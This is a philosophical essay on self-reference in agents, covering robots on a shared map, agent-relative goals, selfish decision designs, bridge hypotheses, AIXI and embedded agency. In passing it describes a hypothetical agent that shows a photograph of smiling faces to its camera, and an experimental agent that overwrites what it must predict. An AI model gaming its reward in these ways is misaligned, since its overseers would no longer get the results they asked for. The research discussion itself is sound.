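Sceptics hold that action requires no thoughts about oneself, and Cappelen and Dever describe a robot, Robbie, that acts without them. Robbie uses cameras, microphones and satellite positioning to build an objective map of its surroundings, with coordinates measured from the centre of the Earth. The robot is one of many objects on the map and is labelled "R". To put a book on the table, Robbie's program finds the book nearest to R, runs the motors to close the gap between R and the book, and carries the book to the table. The designers can add goals as target maps, and Robbie acts to make the world resemble them. Robbie can do all this without representing which object on the map is itself.

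Now suppose the designers build a second robot, labelled "S" on the same map, and copy Robbie's program into it unchanged. The program finds the book nearest to R, plans a route from R to that book, and sends the commands to S's motors, so the second robot sets off as if it were standing where Robbie is. To fix this, the designers have to change one symbol in the program, from R to S, or have the program read the right label from the body it runs in.

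The original program therefore did contain something particular to Robbie, but it was in the instructions and the wiring and did not have to be in the map. It can also be very small, since picking out one robot from n on a shared map takes log₂ n bits, which is one bit for two robots and about ten for a thousand. For François and Anais, the inventory of available actions identifies the agent, because "François ducks" leads to action only in an agent whose inventory contains it.

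The inputs have a similar link. The positioning receiver is inside Robbie's body, and the designers must make its readings set the coordinates of R and not of some other object. Writers on embedded agents use the term "bridge hypothesis" for a hypothesis that connects a description of the world to an agent's own inputs in this way.

The sceptics' argument therefore limits what the example of the hikers can show. An agent need not represent itself as "I", and its map of the world can be one that any other agent could use. But if two agents share a map and follow the same rule, something outside the map has to connect each of them to its own place on it. Cappelen and Dever do not deny this. They accuse their opponents of a fallacy of overrepresentation, the assumption that whatever an action depends on must be represented in the agent's mind. A fielder who catches a fly ball has to run so that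 a certain function of the ball's angle keeps changing at a constant rate, but his body can respond to that rate without his having any beliefs about it.

Wiring can replace information only about things that stay the same. Cappelen and Dever mention a robot whose arm always stays in the same place. The robot does not need to keep track of the arm and can act whenever an object arrives at certain coordinates, because its programmers relied on the arm staying put. If someone moved the arm to another bench, the robot would go on grasping at the old coordinates. A program usually controls the same body throughout, so a designer can specify that body once. But the body's location and the time keep changing, so the robot needs inputs that change with them.

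Cappelen and Dever suspect that much ordinary human action involves no first-person thought, though they call this an armchair guess. Some of their opponents have retreated from claiming that all possible agents need such thoughts to claiming that human beings happen to need them. Cappelen and Dever reply that only empirical research on how the brain produces action could establish this weaker claim.

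## Goals that depend on who holds them

Robbie, the robot in Cappelen and Dever's example, can receive its goals as target maps, which show how the designers want the surroundings to look. Suppose one target map shows object R, which is Robbie, at the charging station, and the designers copy this map into the second robot, S, whose program correctly identifies its own body. S will then push Robbie to the charger and let its own battery run down. The copied map gives S the right goal if the designers wanted both robots to keep Robbie charged, but the wrong goal if they wanted each robot to keep *itself* charged.

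Two agents' goals can differ because the agents have different utility functions over world states, u₁(w) and u₂(w). Their goals can also differ when they share a single function u(w, i), which depends on both the world state w and the agent i who holds the goal. For the goal "keep yourself charged", u(w, i) is 1 if robot i is charged in w and 0 otherwise.

### Two parents and one boat

Two children, Ana and Ben, are in the water on opposite sides of a bay. The only rescue boat has time to reach just one of them. Parent 1 is Ana's parent and parent 2 is Ben's, and both would sincerely say "I want my child to be safe". Let u(w, i) be 1 if parent i's child is safe in w, and 0 otherwise.

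| Outcome | Utility for parent 1 | Utility for parent 2 | Children safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat reaches Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The boat reaches Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The parents accept the same sentence but rank the outcomes in opposite orders. No function v(w) of the outcome alone can represent both rankings, because its value for Ana's rescue would have to be both higher and lower than its value for Ben's. More information would not make the rankings agree. Unlike the courier who had not seen the parcel, each parent may already know everything about the bay, including what the other parent wants.

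The table would look the same if parent 1 simply wanted Ana to be safe and parent 2 wanted Ben to be safe, and a list of types in Harsanyi's sense could record the same payoffs either way. Fixing i in u(w, i) gives a function of w alone, and adding a label for the holder combines a list of such functions into one. The difference appears when the facts about the holder change. Suppose the parents learn that the hospital swapped their babies at birth. A parent who wants their biological child to be safe, whoever that is, will now want the boat to go the other way, but a parent who wants Ana to be safe will not. Most real parents probably have some of both wishes.

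### Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between reasons for action. Thomas Nagel, in *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), calls a reason agent-relative if its general form includes an essential reference to the person it applies to, and agent-neutral if it does not. An agent-neutral reason to want something is that it would reduce wretchedness in the world, and an agent-relative reason is that it would be in one's own interest. If something is in Jones's interest but against Smith's, Jones has a reason to want it to happen, and Smith has "the same reason to want it not to happen".

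The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a more formal version from Nagel's earlier work. Under the principle that every person p has a reason to promote any action A that will make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral because the condition on A does not mention p. If A must instead make p's friend happy, the condition mentions p and the reason is agent-relative. Here p plays the same role as i in u(w, i). Egoism and utilitarianism both apply to everyone, but egoism is agent-relative and utilitarianism is agent-neutral.

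Nagel regards reasons of both kinds as objective, because people other than the agent can understand them, but accepting them has different effects. Anyone who judges that pain is bad, no matter whose it is, is committed to wanting it to stop. But judging that all people have reason to pursue their own interests does not commit someone to wanting anything until they work out what the principle implies for their own case. Similarly, a stranger on the quay could understand both parents' goal, and think it a good one, without preferring that the boat go to either child.

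A theorist could instead give each agent a separate ranking of world states. Wolfgang Schwarz finds this unattractive for moral theories. A theory that forbids killing ten people to prevent the killing of eleven applies equally to everyone, and its values do not seem tied to particular agents. Schwarz prefers a single ranking of centred propositions, which, like Lewis's centred worlds, distinguish people and times within a world. In effect, he prefers one function u(w, i) to a list of functions.

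### When everyone succeeds and everyone does worse

People who share an agent-relative goal can still be in conflict. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes two parents who cannot communicate. Each can either save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If the lesser harm is 2 and the greater is 3, the children suffer the following amounts, with parent 1's child listed first.

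| | Parent 2 saves own child | Parent 2 saves the other's child |
|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 saves own child | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Parent 1 saves the other's child | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Saving one's own child spares that child 2 units of harm, whatever the other parent does. But if both parents save their own child, each child suffers 3 units, and if neither does, each suffers only 2. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person will be worse achieved than if no one had followed it. Such cases can arise when people have different aims, depend partly on one another to achieve them, and cannot influence one another's choices. Parfit thinks two-person cases are rare but many-person ones are common. When fish stocks are falling, for example, each fisherman can feed his own children slightly better by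 not limiting his catch, but if none of them limits it, all the children will be much worse fed.

A common aim cannot be self-defeating in this way. If both parents wanted as little harm to children as possible, each would save the other's child, and the total harm would be 4 instead of 6. Parfit argues that if a group's acts together produce the best possible outcome, no member could have improved it by acting differently, so every member is already following the common aim. But members whose aims don't conflict may still need to coordinate, because each can be doing the best they can given what the others do when the group could do better by changing together.

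Parfit does not think this refutes the theory that each person should pursue their own interests. That theory is about what is rational for an individual, and each individual who follows it does better than they otherwise would have. He proposes revising ordinary morality, with its special duties to one's own children, so that where following it would be self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what better achieves each person's moral aims. The two parents would then save each other's children. He adds that each fisherman should limit his catch provided that enough others do too.

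Parfit also points out that an aim can refer to its holder in more than one place. A parent may want their child to be safe, or may want to be the one who saves the child. He thinks it would be wrong for the parent to insist on being the rescuer when someone else has a better chance of succeeding, though there may be other benefits a child should receive from a parent personally. A utility function for the wish to be the rescuer must depend on who did what, as well as how the child fared.

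### Wanting to be one person in a world and not another

Lewis treats desire the same way as belief. To want to be healthy, or to visit Swindon, is to want to have a certain property. Lewis argues that wanting a property can't always be replaced by wanting some fact about the world. His example is Lingens, the amnesiac in the library. In one possible world, several lost people fit everything Lingens knows about himself, and some of them find their way out while others don't. Lingens neither likes nor dislikes this world as a whole. He wants to live in it as one of those who get out.

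Lewis found a similar problem in the work of W. V. Quine, who considered a cat that wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. If a world contains two such cats, one on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws, that world seems to be both one the cat wants and one the cat fears. Centring the world on one cat solves the problem.

These cases also show that u(w, i) can contain more information than a list of separate utility functions. It can rank two positions in the same world, so that being the person who escapes is better than being the one who stays lost. The functions u₁ and u₂ each rank worlds, but comparing u₁(w) with u₂(w) is meaningless unless they share a common scale. The two gods could agree completely about which world they want and still differ in whether they care which god they are.

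Lewis says that decision theory can allow for this with little change, by applying the agent's probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds. In his example, Lingens knows that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is on the sixth floor of the Stanford library, where the way out is down, and the other is on a low floor of the Widener library, where the way out is up. If both go down, only the one at Stanford gets out, so whether the outcome is good for Lingens depends on which amnesiac he is. If p is his probability of being at Stanford, and getting out is worth 1 and staying lost is worth 0, then going down is worth p and going up is worth 1 − p. Probabilities over worlds alone cannot determine p, because both amnesiacs exist in every world he is considering.

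### Worlds without the person who wants

Lewis goes further and treats every desire as a desire about oneself. On this account, someone who wants there to be no avoidable misery wants to live in a world without it. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that many desires rank worlds in which the person who has them never exists. He would much rather his parents had been happy and childless than that someone had tortured them to death before he was conceived. Many people would also prefer that the Axis lose the Second World War even if it meant they were never born. The function u(w, i) cannot represent these preferences if i must exist in w.

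Nolan contrasts a humanitarian, who wants there to be no poverty, with a "cosmic snob", who wants there to be no poverty in the world he lives in. They can agree completely about worlds that contain them, but the snob's desire does not extend to poverty in a world without him.

A defender of Lewis could reply that this makes no practical difference, because anyone making a decision already exists, and so exists at some time in every outcome they are choosing between. Nolan accepts that Lewis's model is adequate for some purposes, but thinks the difference can still affect behaviour. The humanitarian and the snob may feel differently about a story in which the Axis wins, which could influence whether they read it. Nolan also guesses that the snob would be more likely to accept an offer never to meet a poor person. Someone who believed a charlatan's claim to have a time machine might pay to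 be erased from history, and would then care what the world would be like without them.

The guess about the snob is, as Nolan says, a hunch, and the time machine example works only if the customer is very confused. So the reply works fairly well for choosing actions. But Lewis's proposal looks wrong as an account of what people want, because the humanitarian's goal is a function u(w), and adding an i to it makes it a different goal.

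### Three designs for a selfish agent

People seem to care more about themselves than about others, yet nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers how one could design an agent with selfish values, and finds three possibilities:

1. **Perception.** The agent's utility depends on what it perceives. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward arriving through its own inputs, works like this.
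2. **Description.** The agent's utility depends on the state of the world and never changes. When the designer creates the agent, its utility function includes a description detailed enough to pick it out. Dai has in mind updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all the situations it might face and does not revise that choice in light of what it observes.
3. **Narrowing.** The agent's utility depends on the state of the world but changes as it learns. It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

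Dai objects that perception and narrowing are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using either one would want to replace its own way of making decisions. In a thought experiment that tests this, called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent 10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, a perception agent refuses because it is certain that it will not get the 10,000. A narrowing agent refuses because it has stopped caring about the version of itself that saw heads. Before the toss, both would have wanted to become agents that pay.

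The description design passes this test, but Dai thinks people cannot start out as description agents, because they are not born with the description. They might instead be perception or narrowing agents, or might have started that way and later turned themselves into description agents. A narrowing AI would freeze its current values. A person might think that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to undo the changes. Someone who undid them all the way back to the first observation would no longer be selfish. Or a person might keep their inconsistent way of deciding because they value it. Dai does not choose between these options, and suspects that selfishness raises as many philosophical problems as altruism.

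Several commenters thought the explanation was simpler. One pointed out that people are connected only to their own nervous systems, so they feel only their own pleasures and pains. Dai answered that this is the perception design and has the problem already described. Another commenter argued that evolution would leave mostly agents that promote their own survival. Dai agreed that evolution probably made people selfish, but was asking what kind of decision procedure it had given them.

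Commenters also argued at length about whether AIXI would refuse to pay. AIXI is not computable but considers only computable models of the world, so it cannot find itself in any of them. This makes it hard to say how it would understand the predictor's offer. One commenter avoided this difficulty by replacing AIXI with a much simpler agent that considers only two possible worlds, heads and tails. That agent refuses to pay after seeing tails.

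Another reply treated narrowing as learning what one's values are. "Selfishness" would name a fixed goal that the agent only partly knows, and the agent would learn more from observations about whom it is supposed to benefit. Such an agent would not want to freeze its current estimate, because that would not serve the real goal. The commenter noted that this seems to lead back to the description design.

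The most useful reply about what an agent must contain is that an agent can *point* to itself without describing itself. A file offset is a number that gives a position in a computer's stored data. The same number refers to different data on a different computer, but it still refers to the same data if someone moves the whole computer. A goal could similarly refer to whichever individual it is located in. A newborn could have such a pointer, which answers Dai's worry about how anyone could start life with a detailed self-description. When another commenter suggested that selfishness is just caring about a particular individual, Dai insisted on adding "that happens to be myself", which rules out cases like Robot S, who cares about a particular individual, Robbie, rather than about itself.

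### Copying the agent

The discussion under Dai's post also includes a simpler objection to the perception design. An agent is about to be copied, and one of the two copies will then choose between two options. Option A gives 1 unit of pleasure to the copy that chooses, and option B gives 2 units to the other copy.

Suppose that before the copying, the agent gives itself an equal chance of ending up as either copy. Option A is worth ½ × 1 = ½ to it, and option B is worth ½ × 2 = 1, so it hopes that the copy with the choice will pick B. After the copying, that copy learns that it has the choice. A now gives it 1 and B gives it nothing, so it picks A. The original agent could have predicted this, and would have wanted to change itself beforehand so that the copy would pick B.

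The agent knew from the start that there would be two copies and that one of them would choose. The copy has since learned only which copy it is, and that is enough to reverse its preference.

Applying all three designs to the same case gives these results, with the value of the preferred option first in each pair:

| Whom the agent cares about | Before copying | The copy with the choice |
|---|---|---|
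| Itself, through its perceptions | B (1 against ½) | A (1 against 0) |
| Everyone who shares its observations | B (2 against 1) | A (1 against 0) |
| Anyone who fits a fixed description, if both copies fit | B (2 against 1) | B (2 against 1) |
| The same, if only the copy with the choice fits | A (1 against 0) | A (1 against 0) |
| The same, if only the other copy fits | B (2 against 0) | B (2 against 0) |

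An agent with a fixed description never changes its mind, but it may no longer be selfish after it is copied. If both copies fit the description, each cares about the other as much as about itself. If the description specifies the original body and the copy making the choice has a new body, that copy will work for someone else's benefit, as S does for Robbie. If the description is "the only agent who has certain memories", no one fits it after the copying, so the goal no longer refers to anyone.

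A pointer, by contrast, explains how an agent can favour itself without a self-description, but does not make the agent reflectively consistent. Copying the agent also copies the pointer, and each duplicate refers to the copy that contains it. The copy with the choice is therefore selfish in the ordinary sense and picks A, which the original agent hoped it would not do.

### Mistaken identity

A fixed description can also fail when nobody has a duplicate. Nolan imagines two amnesiacs, D and E, who wake in identical hospital wards. They hear that D has hours of painful surgery ahead and that E should recover smoothly. Neither knows which of them he is, and each hopes that he is not D. Replacing "he" with the patient's own name changes what each is hoping for. D's hope becomes the hope that D is not D, which is impossible, and E's becomes the hope that E is not D, which could hardly be false.

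The replacement would also change what they do. Suppose each bed has a button that gives a painkiller to the patient in it. A patient who wants *his* pain to stop will press it. If he instead wants D's pain to stop, he first has to work out whether he is D. If he is D but concludes that he is E, he won't press the button and will stay in pain. Similarly, if Heimson's only goal were for Heimson to be well fed, he would see no reason to eat while he believed he was Hume.

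A designer could prevent such mistakes by permanently connecting the description to the right body, as the label in Robbie's program is. But then the goal would be selfish because of this connection, not because of the description's wording.

### Goals that mention nobody

Impartial goals have none of these problems. "As many children as possible are safe" gives both parents the same ranking, and copying a parent or giving them amnesia would not change what it refers to. Nagel argues that some values are impartial. If pain were bad only for the person who has it, he would have to believe that he had a reason to take an aspirin for his headache but that there was no reason for him to have one. He imagines a patient with severe burns who understands why his own pain is a reason to want a painkiller, but asks why the pain of the man groaning in the next bed is a reason to want one for that man.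 Nagel answers that the other man's pain is just as awful. He admits that he has trouble arguing for this because he finds it self-evident, and that denying it would not be a contradiction.

According to Christine Korsgaard, Nagel had earlier argued that every agent-relative reason must have an agent-neutral counterpart. If so, parent 1's reason to want Ana to be safe would mean that everyone, including parent 2, has a reason to want this. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel accepts both kinds of reason. The case of the boat suggests why few people would claim that all of a person's reasons are impartial.

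A reward shared by a team can be impartial too. If a delivery company rewards all its couriers for the total number of parcels delivered, the goal is a function u(w) that does not depend on which courier holds it. A designer who can choose the agents' goals can therefore avoid Parfit's dilemmas by giving every agent the same u(w).

A global record can therefore contain an impartial goal, a shared function u(w, i), and a complete list of what every agent wants. But a single ranking of world states suits every agent only if u(w, i) orders those states the same way for every i. (If outcomes are uncertain, the agents must also rank gambles the same way, so their utilities can differ only in scale and zero point.) When the orders differ, as they do for the two parents, each agent needs either its own ranking or the shared function together with the right value of i. An agent unsure of its own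 i, like Lingens, also needs probabilities over who it might be.

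## How an agent inside the world connects a world description to its own inputs

Robbie's designers knew which body its positioning receiver was in, so Robbie never had to find out. An agent that learns about the world for itself starts with a stream of inputs and has to work out what the world is like and where in the world it receives them.

A hypothesis about physics predicts what happens everywhere, but an agent can check it only against its own inputs. Suppose the hypothesis implies flashes in some places and darkness in others, and the agent's camera registers a flash. The flash is evidence for or against the hypothesis only if the agent also has a view about where the camera is and how light affects its signal. To learn from an observation O, the agent needs P(O | H), the probability of O if hypothesis H is true, and a description of physics alone doesn't determine this number.

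### Tiles and colours

The missing part is a bridge hypothesis. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, and other posts from the same series on LessWrong, illustrates the idea with an imaginary program called Cai, which receives colours in groups of four and has to predict the next ones:

- cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow
- cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

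Cai assumes it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid, in which every tile is black, white or grey and changes by fixed laws. It also assumes each group shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

At least two hypotheses fit what Cai has seen so far. Under hypothesis A, black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. The northern tile looked cyan in the third group, so it must have turned black, and the laws need special clauses about when white tiles turn black and back again. Under hypothesis B, the only law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. The northern tile was grey in the third group and looked cyan because grey tiles to the north look cyan. Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge, while B has the simpler physics. They predict different future observations, so Cai can't settle the physics first and add the bridge afterwards.

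An agent also has to balance the simplicity of its world description against the simplicity of the bridge connecting that description to its inputs. If it didn't penalize complicated bridges, it could explain any experience with a universe containing only an apricot, using a separate bridge for each of the apricot's atoms. If it accepted only the simplest bridges, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations.

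Designers could give an agent one fixed bridge, as Robbie's designers did. Bensinger objects that designers don't know exactly how an agent's hardware produces its inputs, and that the hardware may change. A fixed bridge may also leave out the possibility that the agent has no inputs. A version of Cai that could not represent this possibility might expect to keep seeing colours after an anvil crushed the tiles it runs on.

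### Could an agent do without a bridge?

Some commenters doubted that bridges were necessary. One argued that splitting a prediction into a world and a bridge is only a convenient way to organise it, and that infinitely many other models would predict the same experiences. Another objection, close to one Alex Flint raised, is that a purely physical agent that fully understands itself should no longer need to separate its sensations from the rest of the world.

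In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger replies that learning requires both incoming information and something for that information to change. Cai's beliefs would never change without inputs, and without hypotheses it would see colours but expect nothing. If it had both but no bridge, it would collect data and then discard it. This answers objections like Flint's fairly well, since a single universe can contain an agent that uses two formats. It is a weaker answer to the first commenter, because an agent could connect its data to its predictions without separating the physics from the bridge.

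Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai suggested a different approach, updateless decision theory. As one commenter explained it, the agent has a range of possible world programs and a copy of its own source code. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program responds to inputs in this way, the world will turn out like that". To do so, it has to find the parts of the world program that compute the same thing as its own program, and it uses this search in place of a bridge. On the ring of six, the search would find both agent 1 and agent 4, and neither would need to know which one it was. Bensinger left open whether this solved the problem.

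Kosoy and Appel later developed a formal theory for the same purpose in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their hypotheses cover physical states and computations together. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out, and an agent can locate itself by finding its own computation among them.

### Predicting the inputs directly

The best-known theory of ideal prediction has no explicit bridge between a world description and the agent's inputs. Ray Solomonoff proposed the theory in 1964, and *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes it. In this theory, the universe consists of an agent and an environment, which sends the agent one bit per turn. The agent's hypotheses are all the computer programs that print bits. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so a program ten bits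 shorter starts with 1,024 times the weight. As each bit arrives, the agent discards every program that would have printed something else, and it predicts the next bit from the weights of the remaining programs. Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge on the true probabilities if those probabilities are computable.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this method with actions and rewards. It uses the remaining programs to calculate the expected reward of every sequence of actions up to some time horizon, then takes the first action of the best sequence.

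Every hypothesis is already a prediction of the agent's own inputs, so P(O | H) is always defined and the agent never has to work out separately where it is. But a program that predicts a camera's signal by simulating physics still needs a bridge, meaning instructions for finding the camera in the simulation and reading off its signal. One of Bensinger's commenters wrote these instructions as a function f that takes the world state S(t) at time t and returns the agent's input, f(S(t)). AIXI would find f while searching for short programs, so its designers would not have to supply it.

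The simulated world can continue after the machine running the agent has melted, and f(S(t)) is then undefined. The commenter thought AIXI would have to switch to another model of its inputs, with unpredictable results.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they act on the world from outside it. They give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, observes it only through the screen, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Their other example, Emmy, lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and no controller or screen marks the boundary between her and the rest of it.

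Soares gives an example of what a dualistic theory can't represent. A box contains ten prizes. An agent can easily take one, for a reward of 1, or break a code to get all ten, for a reward of 10. But breaking the code takes a lot of computation, which produces heat, and the box destroys its contents if the agent gets too hot. In Hutter's framework, an environment responds only to the agent's actions, so it can't respond to the computation the agent used to choose them.

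Soares describes a further problem with a more realistic agent, one that considers only programs below a certain length that take at most t steps per turn. Running all these programs takes the agent more than t steps per turn, so any program that simulates a world containing the agent must also take more than t. The agent therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it exists.

Despite these objections, Solomonoff's method has a strength as a predictor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that its total logarithmic loss is at most n bits worse than that of any predictor to which it gives a starting weight of 2^−n, even if none of its programs describes the true world. But the known results about how well AIXI *acts* all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try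 to prove the usual criticisms of AIXI as theorems, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its inputs.

Hutter's framework also defines goals by inputs. Soares expects a capable agent rewarded for smiling faces in its video feed to put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. A designer who cares about the world itself could instead ask for something like diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. But then the agent has to find the carbon atoms in whatever program it uses to model physics, and that program may describe quantum fields and have nothing labelled "atom". So an embedded agent needs a second connection, from its world description to its goal. Soares calls finding this connection the ontology identification problem.

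### The price of "here"

If we measure hypotheses by their length, we can count the bits needed to specify where the agent is. Suppose a K-bit program simulates a world with 2^20 (about a million) places where the agent might be, all equally simple to specify. Predicting the agent's inputs also requires a pointer to one of these places, which takes log₂ 2^20 = 20 bits. The full hypothesis is K + 20 bits long and has a weight of 2^−(K + 20). In these terms, Lingens's books gave him the world program but not the pointer.

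Translating physical states into inputs takes more bits. Cai can match three shades with three colours in six ways, so choosing one takes about 2.6 bits. Hypothesis B also has an exception, which involves one of four directions, one of three shades and one of two wrong colours. That makes 24 possibilities, so specifying the exception takes about 4.6 bits. On this rough count, B is the better hypothesis if its simpler laws save more than that.

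The pointer's 20 bits lower the total weight gradually, as the agent makes observations. Before the agent has any inputs, all 2^20 places are possible, and their weights add up to 2^20 × 2^−(K + 20) = 2^−K, the same as if no pointer were needed. Each observation that rules out half of the remaining places halves this total, and after 20 such observations only one place is left. The 20 bits therefore measure how much the agent has to observe to find its place.

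This can change which world the agent believes in. Suppose world P takes 500 bits to describe and has 2^20 places, while world Q takes 510 bits and has 2^5 places. At first, P is 2^10 (1,024) times as probable as Q. If the agent's inputs turn out to match exactly one place in each world, P's weight falls by a factor of 2^20 and Q's by a factor of 2^5, so Q becomes 32 times as probable as P.

An agent may be unable to get all the information it needs to locate itself in a world description. Picking out one agent on the ring of six takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. An agent with input a can use that input to narrow the map to two places, which provides about 1.6 bits, but no message can provide the remaining bit.

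The assumption that all places are equally simple is convenient but unrealistic. There are only 1,023 strings of fewer than ten bits, so at most 1,023 places can have pointers that short. An agent that strictly preferred short hypotheses would favor places with short pointers, such as the corners of a grid, though it may have no other reason to think it is in one of those places.

Ignoring the length of pointers when scoring hypotheses would be worse. A very short program can run every possible program a few steps at a time, and so produce every computable stream of inputs somewhere. If pointer length didn't count, this program would score better than any serious theory of physics, even though it makes no specific predictions.

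### Two agents, two outside worlds

An embedded agent's outside world may contain other agents. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2018) gives a formal account of this. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "Umwelt" to mean the aspects of the world that an animal can perceive and affect.

Ay and Löhr treat an agent and its world as a loop in which the world affects the agent's sensors, the sensors affect its internal state, the internal state affects its actions, and the actions affect the world. Two world states are equivalent for the agent if every sequence of actions it could take would lead to the same probabilities of sensor readings from either state. The agent's Umwelt contains only distinctions between states that are not equivalent.

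An outside observer may be able to distinguish states that the agent cannot. In one example, an agent can only watch a sensor that shows 0 or 1. The sensor always shows 0 in state 2 and 1 in state 3, and in states 1 and 4 it shows either with equal probability. State 1 leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, states 2 and 3 both lead to state 4, and state 4 never changes. Someone who knows these laws can tell state 1 from state 4, because only state 1 leads to a state with a predictable reading. Whichever of these two states the agent starts in, its readings look like endless tosses of a fair coin.

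Ay and Löhr prove that, under some technical conditions, an agent can always have a model that uses only its own distinctions and still predicts its inputs perfectly, so it needs no more of the world than its Umwelt to predict them. But its goal could depend on the difference between states 1 and 4, just as a designer's goal could depend on whether the smiling faces are real.

For two agents, the global state (sₑ, s₁, s₂) lists the environment's state and each agent's local state. Agent 1's outside world is (sₑ, s₂) and agent 2's is (sₑ, s₁). Courier 1's outside world therefore contains the hallway and courier 2's senses, memory and movements, while courier 2's contains the hallway and the senses, memory and movements of courier 1. The two worlds overlap in the hallway, but neither contains the other. Ay and Löhr show that any distinction strictly common to both Umwelten must be about the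 part the two outside worlds share. The agents can come closer to agreement if facts about one of them reliably correlate with facts the other can detect, but in general Ay and Löhr expect their Umwelten to be similar but not identical.

AIXI does badly in such a world because none of the environments it considers contains AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that none contains a second AIXI either. So if two AIXIs shared a world, neither would have a correct hypothesis about it.

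Computable agents have a related problem, because two agents that predict each other by running each other's programs never finish. Demski and Garrabrant describe a theoretical solution called a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The device answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with access to it can treat one another as ordinary parts of the environment, but they still need unlimited processing power.

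### What fits inside the agent

Emmy can't have a model of her world that is accurate in every detail, because the model would have to include Emmy, and therefore itself. One of Bensinger's commenters objected that a program can contain its own complete source code (quining). Another replied that source code doesn't include the machine's memory contents or the voltages in its circuits. Both points seem right. A small agent may have room for its own code and for the laws of physics, if those are short, but not for the present state of everything. Demski and Garrabrant add that even an agent who knew the true laws and the starting conditions might only be able to approximate the consequences.

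In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make the limit exact by building the agent out of its environment. Conway's Game of Life is one environment that meets their conditions. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent's internal state is a finite set of cells, and other cells hold its inputs and outputs. They prove that if the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the internal state over a certain number of steps, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, so each agent has its own limited view even though the same laws apply everywhere on the grid.

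They also prove that there is always some behaviour the agent cannot produce, because its internal state is limited in size. For example, an agent with 20 cells has 2^20 possible internal states, which is enough to store a pointer to one of the million places described earlier, but nothing else. If its input never changed, it would start to repeat itself within 2^20 steps.

An agent is also limited by the information its inputs carry. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, uses "bridge" to mean the physical interface between agent and world, whereas Bensinger uses it to mean a hypothesis about that interface. The agent controls one side of the interface, such as the direction of a camera, and the environment controls the other, such as whether something is blocking the view. Let Q be a hidden fact that matters to the agent and T the record of its observations and actions. Csaky proves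 that any further observations that determine Q must supply at least H(Q | T) bits, the uncertainty about Q that remains given T. If Q has 16 equally likely values and the record has narrowed them to 8, the agent needs at least three more bits. To remember which of the 16 values is correct, it also needs at least 16 distinguishable memory states.

Accurate prediction does not prove that an agent has found these bits. An agent can switch a light off and correctly predict that it is off, without finding out whether it was on. Csaky tested this in a small problem with a four-bit hidden fact. An agent whose only objective was to minimize its final prediction error overwrote what it had to predict. It then succeeded only 6.2% of the time on a task that required the hidden fact, which is the one-in-16 rate expected from guessing. An agent that also got credit for reducing its uncertainty about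 the fact always succeeded. Csaky designed the problem to produce this contrast, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

### Where the agent ends

All these accounts need a boundary between the agent and everything else. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that all four conditions, including the boundary, depend on a frame, meaning a set of choices that an observer has to make before calling anything an agent. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames to later work.

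In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick. If the agent ends at the hand, its inputs are pressures on the palm, and its bridge hypothesis has to account for the stick. If the agent ends at the tip of the stick, the stick is part of its body, and its inputs are contacts with the ground. Specifying the agent's "own perspective" therefore requires choosing a boundary, because the boundary determines what counts as an input.

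But changing the boundary doesn't remove the limits on what each part can respond to. We could treat the two couriers in the parcel case as a single agent with two bodies. This agent has seen where the parcel is because one of its bodies has, but the other body still can't go straight to the correct door until the information reaches it. One courier's ignorance is now a missing connection inside a larger agent, and looking takes as much effort as before.

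Some boundaries are better than others. The result about agents on a grid requires the agent's inputs to include everything outside the agent that can affect its internal state. If heat can alter a robot's memory, a boundary that counts only the camera signal as input doesn't meet this requirement, and predictions based on it will sometimes be wrong. So we can partly choose the frame, but physics determines which choices will work for a given purpose.

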